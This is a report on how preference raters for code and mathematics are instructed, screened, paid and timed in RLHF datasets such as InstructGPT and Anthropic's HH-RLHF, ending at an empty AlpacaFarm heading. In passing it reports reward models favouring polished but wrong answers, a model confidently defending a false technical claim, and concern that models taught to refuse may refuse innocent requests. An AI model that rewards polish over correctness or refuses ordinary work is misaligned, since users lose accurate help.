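# Rater instructions and working conditions in preference datasets that cover code and mathematics

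## What a preference label on code or mathematics can record

A preference dataset records people's judgments about which of two or more answers an AI model gave to the same prompt is better. AI developers use these datasets to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer by predicting which answers people would prefer. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its best-known early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. This report calls the people who compare the answers raters, though some documents call them labelers, annotators, crowdworkers or contractors.

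A computer program or a solution to a mathematical problem is correct or incorrect regardless of what anyone thinks of it. A program, for example, is correct if it does what the prompt asked on every relevant input. Raters are asked which answer is better, which they can decide without checking whether either is correct, and the label doesn't show whether they checked.

### From comparisons to scores

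In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out the procedure in the form that later work on language models adopted. They trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. A neural network learned to assign rewards that fitted these choices, and the robot or program then trained on those rewards. With language models, raters compare written answers instead of clips.

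The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour even if they couldn't produce it themselves. The contractors needed only three to five seconds per comparison. Most people can recognise a backflip on sight, but correct code is much harder to recognise that way.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

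P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that raters choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

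Training adjusts the reward model so that the answers raters chose come out ahead. Each comparison carries a penalty of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is close to zero when the chosen answer is far in front and grows as it falls behind. Now suppose that raters prefer A in a share a of comparisons of some kind. With a score gap of d, the average penalty is

−a log σ(d) − (1 − a) log σ(−d)

and it is smallest where σ(d) = a, that is, where d = log(a/(1 − a)), using natural logarithms. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the same expression for a related method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They also show that mistaken labels move this best-fitting gap away from the one that clean labels would produce. Nothing in the penalty refers to correctness. The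 gap reproduces how lopsided the raters' choices were, for whatever reason they made them.

### Two programs and two solutions

Take a prompt that asks for a Python function returning the largest number in a non-empty list, without the built-in function max. Answer A is this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    """Return the largest number in a non-empty list."""
    best = 0  # the largest value seen so far
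    for number in numbers:
        # keep this number if it beats the current best
        if number > best:
            best = number
    return best
```

Answer B is this:

```python
def largest(a):
    m = a[0]
    for x in a[1:]:
        if x > m: m = x
    return m
```

A is better written than B, with a description, meaningful variable names, and comments that explain each step, but it is incorrect. Its search starts from zero, so it returns 0 for any list that contains only negative numbers. B starts from the first element and is correct. A rater who only reads the code can catch the error, but has to stop at the third line and consider what happens when every number is negative.

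Running the code helps only if the rater picks an input that exposes the error. On [3, 8, 5] both functions return 8, so the rater trusts A more than they should. On [−4, −2, −9] A returns 0 and B returns −2, which shows that A is wrong.

A reference solution, meaning a known correct answer that the rater can consult, might be the single line `return sorted(numbers)[-1]`. It gives the correct output for any list the rater tries, but it resembles neither answer, so the rater still has to try a list of negative numbers. A reference written in the style of B would help more, because the rater could compare the code side by side and see the different starting values.

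*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of such an error, in a short ChatGPT function that should return the sorted common elements of two lists. The function looks right and passes the tests that came with the problem. But its last line converts the sorted list into a Python set, which doesn't keep order, and on another input the elements come out unsorted. The problem belongs to HumanEval, a collection of 164 programming tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. When Liu and colleagues added roughly eighty times as many tests, the share of tasks GPT-4 solved fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set.

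A mathematics prompt might ask for all real solutions of x² = 5x. One answer, neatly laid out, divides both sides by x and concludes that x = 5. A terser answer rewrites the equation as x(x − 5) = 0 and gives x = 0 and x = 5. The only wrong step in the first answer is the division, which is valid only when x isn't zero. Substituting 5 into the equation gives 25 = 25, so the obvious check passes, as it did with the list [3, 8, 5]. A rater who has the reference answer "0 and 5" can immediately see that a solution is missing.

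A reference answer is less useful for judging a solution that reaches the right result by bad reasoning. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical reasoning, 66 of 996 model solutions with correct final answers (6.63%) scored 3 or lower for reasoning on the study's scale. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues observed in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that when no easily checked final answer exists, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. The annotation rules of *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) ask annotators separately about the final answer and the location of the earliest error, and allow all four combinations of a right or wrong answer with sound or flawed reasoning. A plain preference comparison combines both judgments, along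 with any about layout and tone, into a single choice.

### The four conditions

Whether a rater catches the zero in A or the division by x depends on four conditions.

Guidelines, the written instructions for comparing answers, can put correctness first or direct raters to several qualities. The code guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, drew attention to whether answers had enough comments to help a reader understand them. This is a sensible criterion, and function A meets it better than function B.

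Qualifications are the degree, job or test result that admits a rater to the work. An experienced programmer may recognise the starting value of zero as a common mistake, while a rater who has never programmed can judge little beyond the prose around the code.

The time budget can mean the time a developer allows for a task, the time it pays for, or the time raters spend. The three can differ a good deal.

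Means of checking include an execution environment, in which the rater can run the code, and a reference solution.

Raters' instructions and working conditions vary widely. In the 2017 experiments, non-expert contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and judged by eye in a few seconds, and their judgments were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. By contrast, the annotators for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step judgments on difficult mathematics, received detailed instructions and official solutions, and most had advanced degrees in the subject. Three rounds of review followed the first annotation, and the whole effort took more than 500 hours.

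### A simple model of label accuracy

A small model illustrates how much the conditions can matter. Its numbers don't come from any dataset, and only experiments that measure developers' accuracy on code with known errors can supply real ones.

Suppose a rater compares a correct answer with an incorrect one. With probability v the rater truly checks, and then always chooses the correct answer. Otherwise the rater goes by impression and chooses the correct answer with probability q. Label accuracy, the share of such comparisons in which the correct answer wins, is

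a = v + (1 − v)q

If one rater in five checks and the rest effectively choose at random, a = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. The second row of the table lowers q to 0.4 because the wrong answer is more polished, as with function A. In the third row, nearly all raters check.

| Probability of checking (v) | Correct choice without checking (q) | Label accuracy (a) | Score gap, log(a/(1 − a)) |
|---|---|---|---|
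| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.94 |

The gap in the last row is about seven times the gap in the first and more than thirty times the gap in the second.

The third row has a precedent in the reward model of Christiano and colleagues, which assumes a 10% chance that a person responds at random and so caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they did not explain the 10% figure, then estimates the corresponding constant from data. Random error of this kind shrinks the gap but can't reverse it, whereas polish can. With v = 0.2 and q = 0.3, accuracy drops to 0.44 and the gap to −0.24, so a reward model that fits these labels well gives the broken program the higher score.

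*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model needs only to rank answers correctly. By that standard, with unlimited labels, a gap of 0.08 would be as good as one of 2.94 if it had the right sign. With finite labels, small gaps are harder to detect. It takes roughly 100 independent comparisons to distinguish an accuracy of 60% from chance at the usual 95% confidence level, and about 2,400 for an accuracy of 52%.

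The model makes two generous assumptions. One is that checking is perfect. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's own reference solutions. Five were failures on cases such as an empty list, and another made a date checker reject 31 December 1999. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, are broken. Some of their tests reject working code over details the prompt never specified, and others let incomplete fixes pass. If a check gives the right verdict only nine times in ten, accuracy in the third row falls from 0.95 to 0.86 and the gap falls from 2.94 to 1.82.

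The other assumption is that the pairs differ in no other way, so v and q are the same for all of them and the gap reflects only correctness. Real pairs also differ in style, and people have preferences about style. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), experts chose between two solutions to the same Python problem that differed in some stated respect, such as the amount of commenting. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that when people ask a model to edit code, they value clear structure and readability more than language models acting as judges do. In code completion, the human users gave less weight than the model judges to whether the code was functional. A rater who prefers function A for its comments may therefore be expressing a real preference, but the reward model is trained on a single label that doesn't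 separate this preference from the missed error.

### Agreement between raters

Developers often report inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same judgment. Agreement can be high whether nearly all the labels are right or nearly all are wrong. In the model above, two raters who work independently with accuracy a agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². This is 90.5% both for a = 0.95 and for a = 0.05, where almost every rater prefers the polished wrong answer. Low agreement is more informative. If raters agree only 52% of the time on pairs that have one correct answer, their accuracy cannot, under the same assumptions, be far above 60%.

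Annotators sometimes agree on wrong verdicts. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, three annotators looked for the first error in each solution, and the majority decided. Some solutions that passed as correct had final answers that contradicted the reference answers. The researchers could detect these contradictions only because they had reference answers, and they discarded the solutions. They also discarded cases without a majority verdict, and the two exclusions together removed about 15% of the material.

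### Tools that a document does not mention

Published accounts often omit which tools raters could use. This doesn't prove that raters lacked a tool, since a contractor at a computer can open a Python interpreter or a calculator whether or not the developer supplied one. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, mention only in a footnote that some of their labelers used a translation service for instructions in languages they didn't speak. Without the footnote, a reader might have concluded that they had no such help. When a document doesn't mention a tool, a reader can conclude only that it gives no evidence that the developer provided the tool or required its use. Even a statement that raters had an execution environment doesn't establish how many of them ran the code, or on which inputs.

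## OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow written requests. Customers typed about four fifths of the prompts in its comparison data into Playground, OpenAI's website for trying out its models, and raters wrote the rest. Few of the prompts involved code, so raters would have seen it only occasionally, among stories, advertisements and summaries. Ouyang and colleagues describe the raters in a short section and an appendix. They also print part of the guidelines, which the AI company Hugging Face later drew on for its own.

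### Two earlier projects on summaries

The method came from two OpenAI projects in which raters compared summaries. In the first, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), raters from the data-labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries and were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The resulting model mostly copied whole sentences, and raters preferred its summary to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that some raters were checking only for copying, which is quick, and concluded that raters weren't judging the quality the researchers had in mind. The second project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), supervised raters much more closely. The researchers trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room,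 paid them by the hour, and kept those who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with the researchers. Raters were given six criteria, generally in descending order of weight, with accuracy third after essence and clarity. In an example picked to show how accuracy and essence can conflict, four raters chose an inaccurate summary and three chose an accurate one that missed the point of the post. InstructGPT kept the training, the chat room and the use of researchers' own judgments as the standard for raters.

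### Hiring and screening

About 40 contractors did the rating, full-time. OpenAI hired them through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing platform, and kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with it. It wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. It selected them on four criteria:

| Criterion | How OpenAI measured it | Soft cutoff |
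|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive text | Agreement with researchers on which prompts and outputs were sensitive | 75% |
| Ranking outputs | Agreement with researchers on the overall quality of several outputs | 75% |
| Answering sensitive prompts | Researchers' scores, from 1 to 7, for answers the candidate wrote | 6 |
| Recognising sensitive speech about different groups | The candidate's own account of the topics and groups they could judge | None |

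None of the four selection criteria tested programming or mathematics. The ranking exercise used customers' prompts, which may have included code, but OpenAI scored candidates on their agreement with the researchers about overall quality. A candidate who caught a bug the researchers had missed would therefore have lost marks.

Nineteen raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about their background. Their highest qualification was a high school diploma for two (10.5%), an undergraduate degree for ten (52.6%) and a master's for seven (36.8%). None had a doctorate. The published results don't include the subjects of the degrees, so they don't show how many of the 19 could program.

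According to a footnote, OpenAI generally told raters to skip an evaluation if they lacked the knowledge it required, and the interface has a Skip button next to Submit. Raters therefore had to judge their own competence. Someone who has never seen Python will probably skip a Python prompt, but someone who knows a little may feel able to judge a five-line function and still miss a wrong starting value. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how often raters skipped evaluations, or on which subjects.

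### Different priorities for training and evaluation

OpenAI told raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data. When they judged the trained models' outputs in the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

The researchers attribute the difference to the problem of harmful requests. To put harmlessness first in training, they would have had to decide when a model should refuse a request. The right answer varies with the application, and a model that learns to refuse may also start refusing innocent requests. They left the problem for later work. Their reasons have little to do with code, but they describe the priority on helpfulness as applying to the training data in general.

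Only the evaluation guidelines are public. OpenAI describes them in the project's public repository as instructions for "final evaluations on our API prompt distribution", and identifies them the same way in the paper's caption. The instructions behind the training labels are known only from remarks elsewhere in the paper. Raters were to work out what the user wanted, skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, and treat truthfulness as something users implicitly want. They were also to reward "epistemic humility", or readiness to admit uncertainty. The researchers changed the wording during the project as they rewrote confusing passages and revised what they wanted to measure.

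The instruction about humility may have made the model hedge more. When someone asked the finished model what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters, following the instruction, rewarded answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned to do the same. If so, the instruction to put helpfulness first could also have noticeably changed the model's answers. The researchers call for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect labels.

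### Applying the guidelines to a program with a bug

Under the evaluation guidelines, an output is helpful if it follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. Examples include writing in clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. An output is truthful if it contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user. Examples of untruthful outputs are summaries with invented details, false claims about the world, and answers that don't challenge a false premise. None of the printed examples involves code or mathematics.

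When the criteria conflict, raters should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless output. They should choose the more helpful one only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't in a high-stakes domain such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. If two outputs are about equally helpful but untruthful in different ways, raters should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, and mark a tie if they can't tell. In borderline cases, they should consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task.

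Of the two earlier functions for finding the largest number in a list, A is well commented but fails when every number is negative, while B is terse but correct. A rater who doesn't notice the bug will probably choose A, whichever criterion comes first, because both functions seem to work and A is easier to read.

A rater who notices the error on all-negative lists has to decide what kind of fault it is. The description at the top of A, that the function returns the largest number in a non-empty list, is false, so A is less truthful than B. The rater could still prefer A under the exception, because finding the largest number in a list isn't usually a high-stakes task, and they might consider the error slight and the comments a great help to a beginner. But a function that returns wrong answers also does a poor job of solving the user's task. A rater who gives weight to this would not find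 A more helpful, so the exception would not apply and B would be preferred. The customer-assistant question favours B for anyone who plans to run the function.

The incomplete solution of x² = 5x is easier to classify because the claim that x = 5 is the only solution is false. The rater still has to find the missing solution, x = 0.

The reversal of priorities probably mattered less for code than for harmful requests, because a bug that the rater notices counts against an answer under both helpfulness and truthfulness. For code, it probably mattered more whether the rater noticed the bug. The printed guidelines contain nothing about running code, working through a calculation or consulting a reference solution. Stiennon and colleagues required their raters to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post and chose between summaries. This brought out ambiguities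 that the raters might otherwise have missed. Ouyang and colleagues describe no such step for InstructGPT.

### Scores, flags and rankings

For each prompt, the rater first judged every output separately, giving it an overall score from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and answering a series of yes/no questions, or flags. The paper lists eleven flags. Seven concern sexual content, violent content, encouragement of violence or self-harm, denigration of a protected class, harmful advice, opinions and moral judgments. Of the other four, some could in principle register a bug:

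- **Fails to follow the correct instruction or task.** Function A doesn't do what the prompt asked, so a rater could answer yes. But when Ouyang and colleagues report the results, they describe this flag in terms of whether a model attempted the correct instruction, and A does attempt it.
- **Satisfies the constraint in the instruction.** Their example of a constraint is a limit of two paragraphs. The prompt for the two functions rules out the built-in function max, and both comply.
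- **Hallucination.** This meant making up information in closed-domain tasks, where the output should contain only what is in the input, as in a summary. Writing a new function isn't a task of that kind.
- **Inappropriate for a customer assistant.** A rater might consider broken code inappropriate, but the flag would be just as suitable for a rude reply.

None of the flags directly covered whether an answer was correct. When Stiennon and colleagues evaluated summaries, they had used a separate accuracy scale from 1 to 7, and a summary could score at most 5 if it contained any statement, however small, that the original post didn't support. InstructGPT's raters would most naturally have marked down a bug in the overall score. But the reward model learned only from the rankings, so a low score wouldn't have affected it unless the rater also ranked the output lower.

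Finally, raters ranked between 4 and 9 outputs from best to worst, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The 33,207 training prompts could therefore yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before OpenAI removed ties.

Ranking several responses at once saves a great deal of labour, but it also multiplies mistakes. If a rater ranks a polished but broken program first of nine, and the other eight work, that one oversight produces eight wrong labels. Comparisons from the same ranking are also far from independent, which caused a problem in training. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from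 a prompt together and averaging the penalty over them.

OpenAI encouraged raters to give the same rank to outputs of similar quality, and it dropped tied pairs from the training data. A rater who can't tell which of two programs works can therefore tie them, which keeps the pair out of the training data.

### Time and pay

The account of data collection gives no figures for how much time labelers were allowed, were paid for or actually spent on a task. The closest is a timer reading 05:39 in a screenshot of the interface. This single reading may not come from real work, since the prompt has the placeholder "{article}" where a news article should be. The task was also probably unfinished, since the page counter is at 3 of 11.

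The screenshot gives an idea of the workload. It shows eight flags, so a prompt with nine outputs would require nine scores and 72 yes/no answers before the rater began to rank. Each output could be up to 1,000 tokens long, or roughly 750 English words, though many were surely much shorter. A rater who wanted to test nine programs on a list of negative numbers would have had to do that in addition to answering these questions.

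More is known about how long raters spent in the earlier summary project. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of hours of raters' time. They released 64,832 comparisons. Each thousand hours equals a little under a minute per comparison, so the average was probably two minutes or more. The summaries were at most about 48 tokens long, and the original posts were usually a few paragraphs. Raters were paid by the hour, so they had no direct reason to rush, although the minimum standard for speed limited how long they could spend. There is no total for InstructGPT that would allow a similar estimate.

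In a second survey, on job satisfaction, 17 of 19 respondents agreed that the pay was fair, nine of them strongly (47.4%) and eight less so (42.1%). The other two neither agreed nor disagreed. All 19 said the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. The survey was voluntary and covered only about half the team. Ouyang and colleagues don't state the rate of pay or whether raters were paid by the hour or by the task, so it's unclear from the answers whether raters who worked slowly and carefully earned less.

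### How much code there was, and how often raters agreed

Ouyang and colleagues do not give the share of code in the data. They say only that code and languages other than English form "a tiny minority" of it. They sort customers' prompts into ten kinds of use, with no separate category for code or mathematics. The largest are generating text (45.6%) and open-ended questions (12.4%). The sample prompts they invented to resemble real ones include a request to identify the programming language of some Java code and a question about how to differentiate the sine function.

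OpenAI's researchers took InstructGPT's ability to answer questions about code as a sign that training on other material carries over to code. If that is right, the reward model's scores for programs probably depended more on what raters liked in prose than on any judgments of code. The researchers didn't measure the model's performance on code, but they print an example in which the user asks what a list called C is for in a function that computes binomial coefficients. InstructGPT's answer is fluent and roughly right, but the researchers note that it "isn't quite correct" without explaining why. One flaw is the claim that the function runs through the values of n and r. Both stay fixed, while C holds successive rows of Pascal's triangle, the table in which each number is the sum of the two above it.

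GPT-3 answered the same question by listing four multiple-choice options without choosing one. A rater could correctly prefer InstructGPT's answer without seeing the flaw. Pairs this uneven were probably uncommon in the training data, because most of the outputs came from models already trained on answers written by people. Two fluent answers, one of them wrong, are much harder to judge by impression.

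Raters who produced training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 percentage points). A separate group, hired from the same companies without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that screening raised agreement. Neither figure is a good measure of agreement on code. If programs made up 1% of the comparisons and raters agreed on them only half the time, as they would by chance, overall agreement would be lower by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

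OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money. In the earlier summary project, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77% when Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three raters instead of relying on one. They too usually collected one label per comparison, so that they could get more comparisons.

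## Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and other crowd collections

Anthropic built HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons for training a "helpful and harmless" assistant. It relied much more on raters' own judgment than OpenAI did, which screened its raters and gave them written criteria. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data.

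Raters asked a language model for help with any task that could be done in text. At each turn they saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, and the helpfulness data contained about 118,000 comparisons in total. In a separate harmlessness task, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the worse reply. Only the helpfulness task has much bearing on code and mathematics.

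Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts, whereas InstructGPT's mostly judged answers to customers' prompts. Anthropic's raters who had never programmed were unlikely to ask for a program, so they didn't have to judge one. Raters could also test an answer by asking a follow-up question, but only after they had chosen between the first two replies. For example, a rater who had been shown the function that starts its search from zero could then ask what it returns for a list of negative numbers.

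Bai and colleagues deliberately chose conversation because they wanted tasks that were as intuitive and familiar as possible. They expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage over other techniques where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. Code is close to the opposite. A few tests can establish that a function fails on negative numbers, while a reader may well favour it intuitively because of its comments. By the researchers' own reasoning, then, program correctness was a poor subject for this kind of labelling.

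### What Anthropic told raters about honesty

Anthropic mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset checked more intensively. But using many raters doesn't cancel out an error they share, for example if most of them prefer a commented function without noticing its bug.

The researchers were more explicit about honesty, telling raters that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should try to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. But they didn't expect raters to do much fact-checking, and they report that raters often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, which the researchers considered one of the easiest kinds of falsehood to expose. They also thought other techniques might be better than human feedback at making models honest, which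 may be why they accepted so little checking.

Raters saw basic instructions in a pop-up window, which linked to a separate page of detailed guidance and examples, included in the paper's appendix. There Anthropic warned them that the model often made up facts, websites and statistics. It asked them to "fact check the AI" when a reasonable-looking claim referred to something specific, and to be very careful not to reward a falsehood. In one example, a user wants to introduce a new dog to a cat, and a bad reply claims that 70% of owners have this problem and recommends always feeding the animals side by side. Anthropic explains in a note that the advice is incorrect and the statistic invented.

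Anthropic asked raters to check facts but didn't rely on them to do it. Raters often seem to have skipped even opening a link, which takes a few seconds, much less time than testing a program on several inputs. The published excerpts contain nothing about running code or working through a calculation. The request to check specific claims could cover a comment that a function returns the largest number in a list, but all the examples concern facts in ordinary prose.

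The instructions told raters to choose a button near the middle of the scale if two replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. Anthropic left out comparisons with the weakest degree of preference, much as OpenAI discarded ties. This would not have removed wrong labels from raters who felt sure of their choice.

### Errors that raters are likely to miss

Bai and colleagues recognised that raters would miss some errors. As an example, they print the model's account of the origin of "gaol", which contains mistakes they think most readers couldn't find without a reference work. They conclude that once errors become that subtle, raters no longer penalise them properly, and training may stop rewarding what the developer wants.

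Another of their sample conversations shows how this could happen with a technical question. A researcher asked why programs running under Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers, weren't responding to the shutdown signal. The model suggested that Kubernetes wasn't passing the signal on. The researcher objected that the documentation says it does, and the model replied that this happens only in certain configurations. In fact, Kubernetes sends the signal by default. The researchers present the exchange without commenting on its accuracy. A rater who didn't know the system could easily have found the explanation convincing, and even one who checked would have had to trust the documentation over the model's confident answer.

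The reward model had a similar weakness. In its three most confident mistakes on a set of test comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier, it preferred a polished but misleading reply to one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading reply put the number of electors in a US presidential election at 270 and the number needed to win at 250. The correct figures are 538 and 270. The test was harder than the reward model's usual task because people had written these replies, and it had been trained only on replies by models. The scores of a reward model trained on the helpfulness data alone predicted raters' choices with about the right degree of confidence, so it was a good model of the raters, including any tendency they had to overlook errors.

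### Choosing raters by how they wrote

Anthropic recruited its first raters from United States workers who held the "Masters" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks. About 20 of the most prolific workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, kept the best, and vetted others from Upwork in a similar way. The resulting 30 or so "select" workers, roughly half from each site, received the high-priority tasks. A larger group from MTurk worked mostly on the harmlessness task.

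The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting discussions with the model would also judge its replies better. Writing was easy to spot-check, so they used it to choose raters and didn't filter them by label quality. The guess is reasonable for advice or essays but much weaker for programs, since someone can discuss history with sophistication without knowing why a search for the largest number shouldn't start from zero.

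In an anonymous survey, 20 of 28 select workers reported a college, graduate or professional degree, but the published results don't give their fields of study. Bai and colleagues thought their raters most likely had little coding expertise, and never told them to probe the model's coding abilities. A message with ideas for more advanced conversations suggested rewriting text in another style, asking questions about a long document, and requesting very short or very thorough answers, but included no programming or mathematical tasks. The researchers say the data therefore contain no significant number of conversations about code.

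The researchers later compared their own choices with raters' choices on about 320 examples and found that the two agreed about 63% of the time. They call this poor compared with similar projects, including InstructGPT. Their largest reward model agreed with them slightly more often than the raters did. They suspected that the sample was unusually difficult, because the reward model also predicted raters' choices less well on it than on the full test set. The examples came from general conversation, so the 63% figure doesn't measure how accurately these raters would have judged programs.

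A strict agreement threshold for selecting raters could have removed people who asked demanding technical questions and kept those who stayed with easy ones. When Anthropic tried having raters review one another's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Choosing between replies became harder as conversations became more sophisticated.

### How payment affected speed

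Anthropic paid Upwork workers by the hour and MTurk workers by the task. The two groups of select workers were similar in size, but the MTurk group usually supplied 80–85% of their combined comparisons each week. MTurk workers opted into more work, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that paying them by the task "incentivized quicker conversations". The researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on sites like Upwork, where hourly pay was simple to arrange.

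When raters receive a fixed payment per conversation, checking answers lowers their hourly earnings. If a conversation normally takes ten minutes and a rater spends another five testing a program, their hourly earnings fall by a third. A rater paid by the hour loses nothing by taking the extra time. Raters on later projects have told journalists about similar pressure.

Anthropic aimed to pay all workers well above California's minimum wage, and it often gave MTurk workers bonuses when they ran into technical problems. It also raised the payment per task when raters pointed out that some models were slow to respond. These models generated several candidate replies, most often 16, and used a reward model to select among them. Bai and colleagues don't mention any extra payment for time spent checking, or say how long a comparison took.

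Late in the project, Upwork workers could also edit one of the model's replies, and Anthropic recorded the edited version as better than the original. With code, this could have produced unusually informative comparisons. A programmer who corrected the starting value in the broken function would have created two programs that differed only in the bug, so neither comments nor variable names could explain the preference. But Anthropic assumed that every edit was an improvement, and edits affected less than 10% of the data from this last phase.

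### Testing the feedback on Python models

Although the feedback contained little code, Anthropic tested whether training on it could be combined with programming skill. The researchers started with language models they had further trained on Python code from GitHub. They then applied their usual RLHF training, with a reward model and prompts drawn from the general conversations, and tested the models on HumanEval's programming tasks.

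RLHF generally lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones. To make sure that the result didn't depend on one sampling method, the researchers tried ten combinations of settings for their largest models, with 52 billion parameters, and used the best result for each. The RLHF version did better whether it had one attempt at each problem or up to 100. Bai and colleagues describe the gains as modest and suggest that they came from generally better instruction following.

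The experiment shows that training a large model to please raters in conversation need not make it worse at programming. It provides almost no evidence about whether raters can recognise correct programs, because they had judged hardly any. HumanEval's tests checked whether the model's programs were correct, but only after training.

Two further results suggest that the labels added little specific to code. A model without RLHF, given a prompt with a couple of code examples, scored slightly higher than the RLHF version. RLHF also brought no improvement over the original models when the prompt contained buggy code, which usually makes a model's own code worse. The researchers had hoped that a fully aligned model would try to write correct code despite the bugs.

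Anthropic's researchers ran no comparable experiment for mathematics. In one of their conversations, the trained assistant wrote that five is greater than seven. When a researcher objected that seven is five plus two, it gave a muddled reply that ended by calling five the smaller number. Nearly any rater would have caught the original mistake, so careless rating probably doesn't explain it. The model's limitations or a shortage of arithmetic in the conversations seem more plausible.

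### Instructions from three projects in 2023

In 2023, three projects published instructions for raters whose tasks could include code. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) sets out the rules for comparisons at Hugging Face. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used crowdworkers' comparisons of answers to test how well language models imitate human raters. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset created by more than 13,500 volunteers.

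None of the three sets of instructions told raters how to check a program. Someone who came across unfamiliar code had to apply the general rules:

| Instructions | How to decide which answer is better | What to do if the subject is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert | Choose the answer you personally find more useful | Do light research or skip the task |
| Dubois and colleagues | Use your own judgment and preference, after considering helpfulness, natural language, accuracy and taste | No instruction |
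| Kilcher and colleagues | Put factual accuracy and helpfulness first | For ratings of single replies, do research and skip the task if still unsure; no such instruction for rankings |

#### Hugging Face

Lambert based his instructions partly on OpenAI's public guidelines for InstructGPT, but his don't mention truthfulness, which OpenAI had put first alongside harmlessness. The faults he listed are all visible on a quick reading, such as replies that promise to do the task without doing it, turn into an unrequested conversation between a person and an AI, or break off in mid-sentence. A rater looking for these faults would not catch the error in the function that fails on negative numbers.

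His example of an unfamiliar subject is a prompt about two Harry Potter characters, for which a few minutes of research would probably be enough. With code, a rater might look up an unfamiliar command and still not think to test the code on a list of negative numbers. Raters who judged two answers equal still had to favor one slightly, by picking 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 8.

Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?* describes an evaluation in which raters hired through Scale AI also used a scale that ran up to 8. They judged truthfulness as well as helpfulness. Lambert may have written his instructions for this evaluation. If he did, the raters must have received further guidance elsewhere.

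#### AlpacaFarm

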